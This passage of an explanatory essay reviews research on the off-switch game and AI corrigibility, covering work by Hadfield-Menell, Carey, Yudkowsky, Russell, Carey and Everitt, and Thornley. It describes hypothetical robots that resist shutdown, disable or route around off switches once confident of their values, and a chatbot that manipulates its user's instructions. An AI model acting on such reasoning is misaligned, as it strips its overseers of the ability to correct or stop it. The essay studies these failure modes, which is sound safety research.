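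It might also be right for R not to defer when it has good reason to distrust H's answer. Neth agrees, provided that R's initial beliefs about people are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what people want, and his most damaging point is that writing down the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. If H's answers can mislead, whether R leaves its switch alone depends on details that the theorem seemed to let designers ignore.

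Neth argues that even rare failures to defer would matter, because a single one could be irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange for ever. He also sees no good reason to expect such failures to be very rare, since people often send misleading signals. This shifts the burden of proof, but he doesn't estimate how frequent failures would be or show that they would be common. He concludes that advocates of "provably beneficial" AI must choose between strong assumptions, which support interesting theorems about machines that may never exist, and weak ones, which cover more machines but prove little.

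The one-round assumption also leaves out what R could learn from H over time. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a longer version that he studied with Smitha Milli, in which H repeatedly tells R which of ten actions she would like and R decides whether to comply. R becomes less uncertain over the rounds, so H has a reason to use her early choices to teach it. If R's model of her values is sound, R produces more value by weighing her instructions than by always obeying them.

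### Do any existing systems meet the assumptions?

Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell did not expect assistance games built with the methods of the time to reduce extreme risk much, but he told Filan that researchers could still use the theory to decide where to invest, above all in methods for estimating uncertainty about people's goals.

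*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind, since built for the computer game Minecraft. It helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 structures. A neural network predicts the player's next action and the probability that each type of block belongs in each position, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its moves. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, it removed the other excess blocks.

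This assistant shares the player's goal and is uncertain about it, as Theorem 1 requires. But its model of human behaviour comes from 18 building sessions by five people, and the game has no off switch. In a side experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded a different assistant only for its own building. They warn that this could be dangerous because it might give the assistant a reason to stop the player from acting. They leave language models to future work, and say that the usual way of training them on human ratings doesn't encourage uncertainty about what the user wants.

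Even a robot that is uncertain about the goal can be impossible to correct if it misunderstands why people act as they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which H and R build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one. H wants both new blocks at the side, but R thinks she probably wants an L, with one at the side and one on top. A standard goal-inferring robot assumes she places her block as if she were working alone. A block at the side fits both shapes, so R learns little from it. If R starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L, it will complete the L wherever she puts her block.

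Their remedy is a robot that expects H to consider its response when she chooses her move. It reasons that someone who wanted the L would have put her block on top, so a block at the side means she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy is optimal and quick to compute in games where H can signal each goal with a different move without losing any reward. Assistance games in general remain too hard to solve exactly.

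In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model assistant to maximise the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, rather than an inferred reward, so that it leaves important decisions to her. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a larger share of them. Because it defers for a different reason from the robot in Theorem 1, its success is not evidence that uncertainty about goals produces deference.

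Researchers are still developing tests of whether language models resist shutdown. One method, *ShutdownMod* (2026), turns any record of an AI agent's actions into such a test. Theorem 1 describes a robot that pursues H's utility, is unsure what that utility is, and treats her decision as evidence about it. Nobody has shown that current language models meet these conditions, so the tests can neither confirm nor refute the theorem. A model may resist shutdown because it fails to meet one of the conditions, or comply only because it has learned to follow instructions.

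## What did MIRI researchers object, and what has been said in reply?

In the off-switch game, the robot may be unsure what an action is worth, but the true value is always among the possibilities it considers. MIRI researchers doubted that real programmers could guarantee this. They also argued that even a correctly programmed robot would defer only until it had learned enough about people to manage without them.

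### Leaving out what matters

The Berkeley group found a version of the first problem in its own work. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed the repeated version of the game, in which H gives R orders. Each action has several features, and its value to H is a weighted sum of them. R sees the features and infers the weights from H's orders. This works well if R has the right list of features.

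A hotel example based on their reasoning shows what can happen if the list is incomplete. Suppose the assistant sees only prices, and its owner tells it to book the middle-priced of three hotels because it is quiet. The cheapest hotel is best if she likes low prices, and the most expensive is best if she likes high ones. No preference about price makes the middle one the single best choice, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake and overrides it, even if it is her first.

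In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes produced less value than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still produced more value than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which R obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each order, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to carry the order out. If they often would not have, its list of features is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

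Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the choice between weighing orders and just obeying them depends on how well the designers think they have identified the relevant features. Filan asked whether R could tell an irrational person from one who has information that R lacks. Hadfield-Menell said that in some cases it couldn't. A pattern in someone's brain might predict what she will do next, but observation alone can't show whether it is anticipation of ice cream or the trigger for a tic she would like to be rid of.

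### A sign error

Ryan Carey, then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, examined a cruder mistake. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents his work as a response to "The Off-Switch Game". *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which R chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only H knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. If so, R believes that the risky option is worth 2 or 54 and does not suspect an error.

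The faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever θ is, so nothing H tells it about θ makes a difference. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. If H orders R to shut down partway through, R still expects to gain at least 2 by carrying on and 0 by shutting down. In half of the faulty cases, θ is 1 and H loses 50. This has a 5% chance of happening, which makes her average loss from it 2.5 in a game where she can never gain more than 2. Even if R does the best thing in every other case, the game is worth −1.05 to her.

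Carey then hard-codes R to obey shutdown orders. H can now order the safe option and shut R down if it takes the risky one. She earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. This works until R finds a route to the risky outcome that avoids the point where H can order a shutdown. A faulty R takes that route, and her expected loss is 2.5 again.

Giving R a large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too, so H gains nothing. Carey also tries a simple form of Armstrong's utility indifference, in which R receives the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. R then won't bypass the button if doing so would reduce its reward at all, but it will if it gains even slightly, perhaps by reusing the button's parts.

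One reply is that R should have suspected the error. Suppose R thought there was a 10% chance that it had the sign wrong, and believed that H gives the wrong order 1% of the time. H's shutdown order would then raise the probability of disaster from 5% to 84%, and R would stop. Carey answers that a designer would have to make R uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values. The designer would need shortcuts, which could contain their own errors.

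He also doesn't think the test proposed by Milli and colleagues would catch every error. He imagines that R's software confuses a good action with a bad one. R sees H choose what it takes to be the same action every time, predicts her perfectly and passes the test, but then always takes the bad action itself. If the good action was shutting down, R will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey thinks a shutdown button is for when every other assurance has failed, including when the AI system has already received the programmers' objection and rejected it. The button should therefore work even if the rest of the software has critical errors. He would rather have a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that can override everything else, and a system that has no incentive to damage or evade the module and a small incentive to keep it. He concludes that it seems "quite feasible"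 to describe such a system within CIRL. So he objects to relying on uncertainty alone, and assistance games could still be part of the design. But he doesn't provide that design, and his own examples with the detour suggest that removing the incentive to evade the module would be the hard part.

### Fully updated deference

The other objection applies even if the software has no bugs. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it around 2017 in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article for Arbital, a website that explained MIRI's ideas, among other subjects. He imagines an AI that thinks one of three goals is the right one and believes that people know which. When it starts work on the first, its programmers head for the off switch, so the AI concludes that the first goal is wrong and gives the other two a 50% chance each.

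The AI could carry on regardless, bet on one of the remaining goals, pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and leave people to pursue the right goal themselves. Suppose the compromise would score 5 out of 10 on the right goal, and people on their own would score 6. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even though people are less capable than the AI, and this is the argument for deference. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, then pursue it. If it would score nearly 10 that way, it has no reason to accept 6. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned which goal is right.

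The formula for two possible outcomes, Δ = 10(p − e), shows the same thing inside the off-switch game. Here p is the probability that R gives to the action being bad, and e is H's error rate. If e is 2% and p is 10%, Δ is 0.8 and R defers. If R studies H's wishes until p falls to 1%, Δ is −0.1 and R would rather disable the switch. With a perfectly rational H, Δ is 10p, which shrinks towards zero as R learns but never becomes negative. This holds only if R believes that H never errs. A robot that has settled on the wrong values will see people try to stop it for what look like bad reasons, and will probably conclude that they do err.

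Yudkowsky argues that trying to prevent this by making R believe it can't learn any more would undermine R's reason to defer. R defers because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal, which means it can learn the goal by watching them. If R thinks their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer to them. It will average over its remaining uncertainty and act as if it had a fixed goal.

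People need the off switch mainly if the AI finishes learning with the wrong values, and in that case it resists being switched off. The AI also has a reason to stop people from rewriting the rule by which it learns, as Soares and colleagues argued in 2015. Yudkowsky thinks a solution might require an AI that believes its own reasoning about its goal will go wrong even after it accounts for that belief. He doesn't know how to build one.

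Hadfield-Menell and colleagues revised the paper on this point. In the November 2016 version, they expected their approach to avoid giving R incentives to mislead H. In the last version, they call it an "important limitation" that R can learn about its objective only from H's use of the switch. If R had other sources, they write, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

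An earlier example shows the size of that incentive. With p at 20% and e at 10%, deferring has an expected payoff of 7. Suppose R can find out for certain, without losing any payoff, whether the action is good. If R disables the switch first and then acts only if the action is good, its expected payoff is 8. If it learns the same thing but leaves the final decision to H, its expected payoff is 7.2, because she will wrongly stop a good action 10% of the time. If H never erred, both would be worth 8. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, makes the general point that deference is "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration".

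### Does the objection assume the conclusion?

In 2021, Filan put the objection to Hadfield-Menell that the robot will at some point have learned all it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if people's preferences drift. He agreed that a robot that had set up its inference correctly and truly resolved its uncertainty would not need an off switch. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational agents in the limit, and expected managing goals to matter as much in future AI as achieving them.

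Drift in H's wishes helps only if it keeps R's uncertainty above H's error rate. In the example with a 2% error rate, her wishes would have to change often enough to keep p above 2%, and R would have to be unable to follow the changes just by watching her. Avoiding fully rational agents is a more thorough answer, but it gives up the assumption the theorems depend on.

A stronger defence of the Berkeley approach is that none of the three goals in Yudkowsky's example has to be what people really want. If the AI starts by giving the true goal some probability, and learns correctly, it will resist shutdown only when resisting is better for people. In the calculation above, the robot that disables the switch produces 8 for H on average, while the deferential one produces 7.2. On this view, fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. The remaining problems are misspecification and the cost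 of building machines whose beliefs stay accurate when cheaper ones might perform just as well.

That is correct, but it sets aside the problem corrigibility was meant to address. People want a machine they can correct because they don't expect to write down the right starting beliefs, or because human behaviour may fit several sets of values even given unlimited data. If uncertainty produces correctable machines only when the starting beliefs are right, it gives no protection against getting them wrong. Uncertainty could still be useful for a time, since a machine might be far from having learned all it can, and research on how people make mistakes might improve quickly enough to keep its starting beliefs acceptable.

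### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander got the two sides to answer each other in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it to let them shut it down because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI instead asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips.

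Russell replied that an AI could be that sure of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. If the designers had ruled out people's true goal but allowed one that would give people 99.9% of the same value, he argued, people would still probably do far better than by their own efforts. He also denied that having a machine learn human values merely moves the problem up a level, since someone who can't find the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head still makes progress by writing an algorithm to find it.

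Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he thought that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people could trust to run things but couldn't correct. If the programmers left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it. He also argued that an AI would stop learning once more evidence was no longer worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. He expected that by then, under any rule anyone knows how to state, its average estimate would be disastrously far from human values.

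Russell also addressed the possibility that R would avoid shutdown to keep observing. In the off-switch game, he said, continuing to observe is an action that R can propose. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object, and if it isn't, R will ask first. This is a good answer for a robot that still expects to learn something from H's decision, but it doesn't cover one that has finished learning and is ready to act.

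Alexander concluded that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. He thought Yudkowsky was right if it could, and Russell if it couldn't. Neither gave much evidence on that question in the exchange. Russell's 99.9% assumes that a small error in the starting beliefs leads to a small loss, and Yudkowsky asserted that every known rule would end in disaster. Yudkowsky also said that nobody knows how to give a modern AI a goal of this kind, and Russell answered that this is true only of systems based on deep learning. But nearly all leading AI systems are based on deep learning.

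### Where the debate went

Carey returned to the problem with Tom Everitt of DeepMind. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent playing an assistance game will shut down whenever H, given what she knows, would be better off if it did, provided that:

- R can tell from its observations exactly what H values.
- R's decision to shut down actually takes effect.
- H doesn't ask R to shut down when there is no need.
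- R knows everything that H has observed.

They say these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances. The first describes a robot that has finished learning and arrived at the right values, and even that robot may not leave H in control. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user's instructions and does the opposite of what she says, but still stops at the right times because it has worked out what she wants. The chatbot has still failed her if she simply wanted it to obey.

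Carey and Everitt also prove a result closer to the Berkeley argument. The result concerns an agent that is uncertain about H's values, can reliably shut itself down, doesn't shut down indiscriminately, and never makes shutting it down too harmful. Such an agent can be sure of stopping when it should only if it helps H judge correctly and then obeys her. Uncertainty therefore supports obedience while it lasts. For cases where it doesn't last, they propose constraints that require the agent to obey H, keep her well enough informed, and remain safe to shut down. They acknowledge that applying these constraints exactly would require H's true utility function, and anyone who had that would need the constraints much less.

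In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) dropped the human's values from the model and proved three theorems about an agent's preferences alone. The first shows that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second shows that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The third shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

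*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) spells out one of the conditions, which is that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same. An uncertain robot in the off-switch game does care, because in the hotel example it values a booking that the owner has approved more highly than one made without asking. Once the robot has learned exactly what the hotel is worth to her, her approval adds nothing, so it values the two bookings equally and meets the condition. If there is then any chance that she will wrongly refuse a good booking, by Thornley's first theorem we should expect the robot to try to stop her. This is fully updated deference again, reached without any assumption about where the robot's values came from.

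Thorstad doubts that such theorems show much about catastrophe because, he argues, the step from them to existential risk needs further assumptions. He points to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when he asks, as an example of how a preference for carrying on needn't make an agent resist a request to stop. He also argues that the technical remedies make AI systems perform considerably worse.

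Other researchers have looked for designs that don't depend on the machine sharing human goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown and doesn't try to prevent or cause it. The off-switch result, by contrast, requires an agent that already tries to serve a person's utility, and building such an agent remains a difficult open problem.

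MIRI has become more pessimistic about the subject. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No, not by default" to the question of whether a smart AI would let its developers change its goals if it could stop them. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important [IABIED Resources]*, who worked on the supplement, recalls that MIRI had made "a pretty concerted attempt" to solve corrigibility and had brought in talented people to help.

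Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, told the podcast host Wiblin in October 2025 that he largely agrees with the book and thinks stopping the race to superintelligence is of the utmost importance. But he also argues for training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect from correction. He considers this strategy high-risk. At the time of the interview, essentially nobody had tested it, and there were no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.
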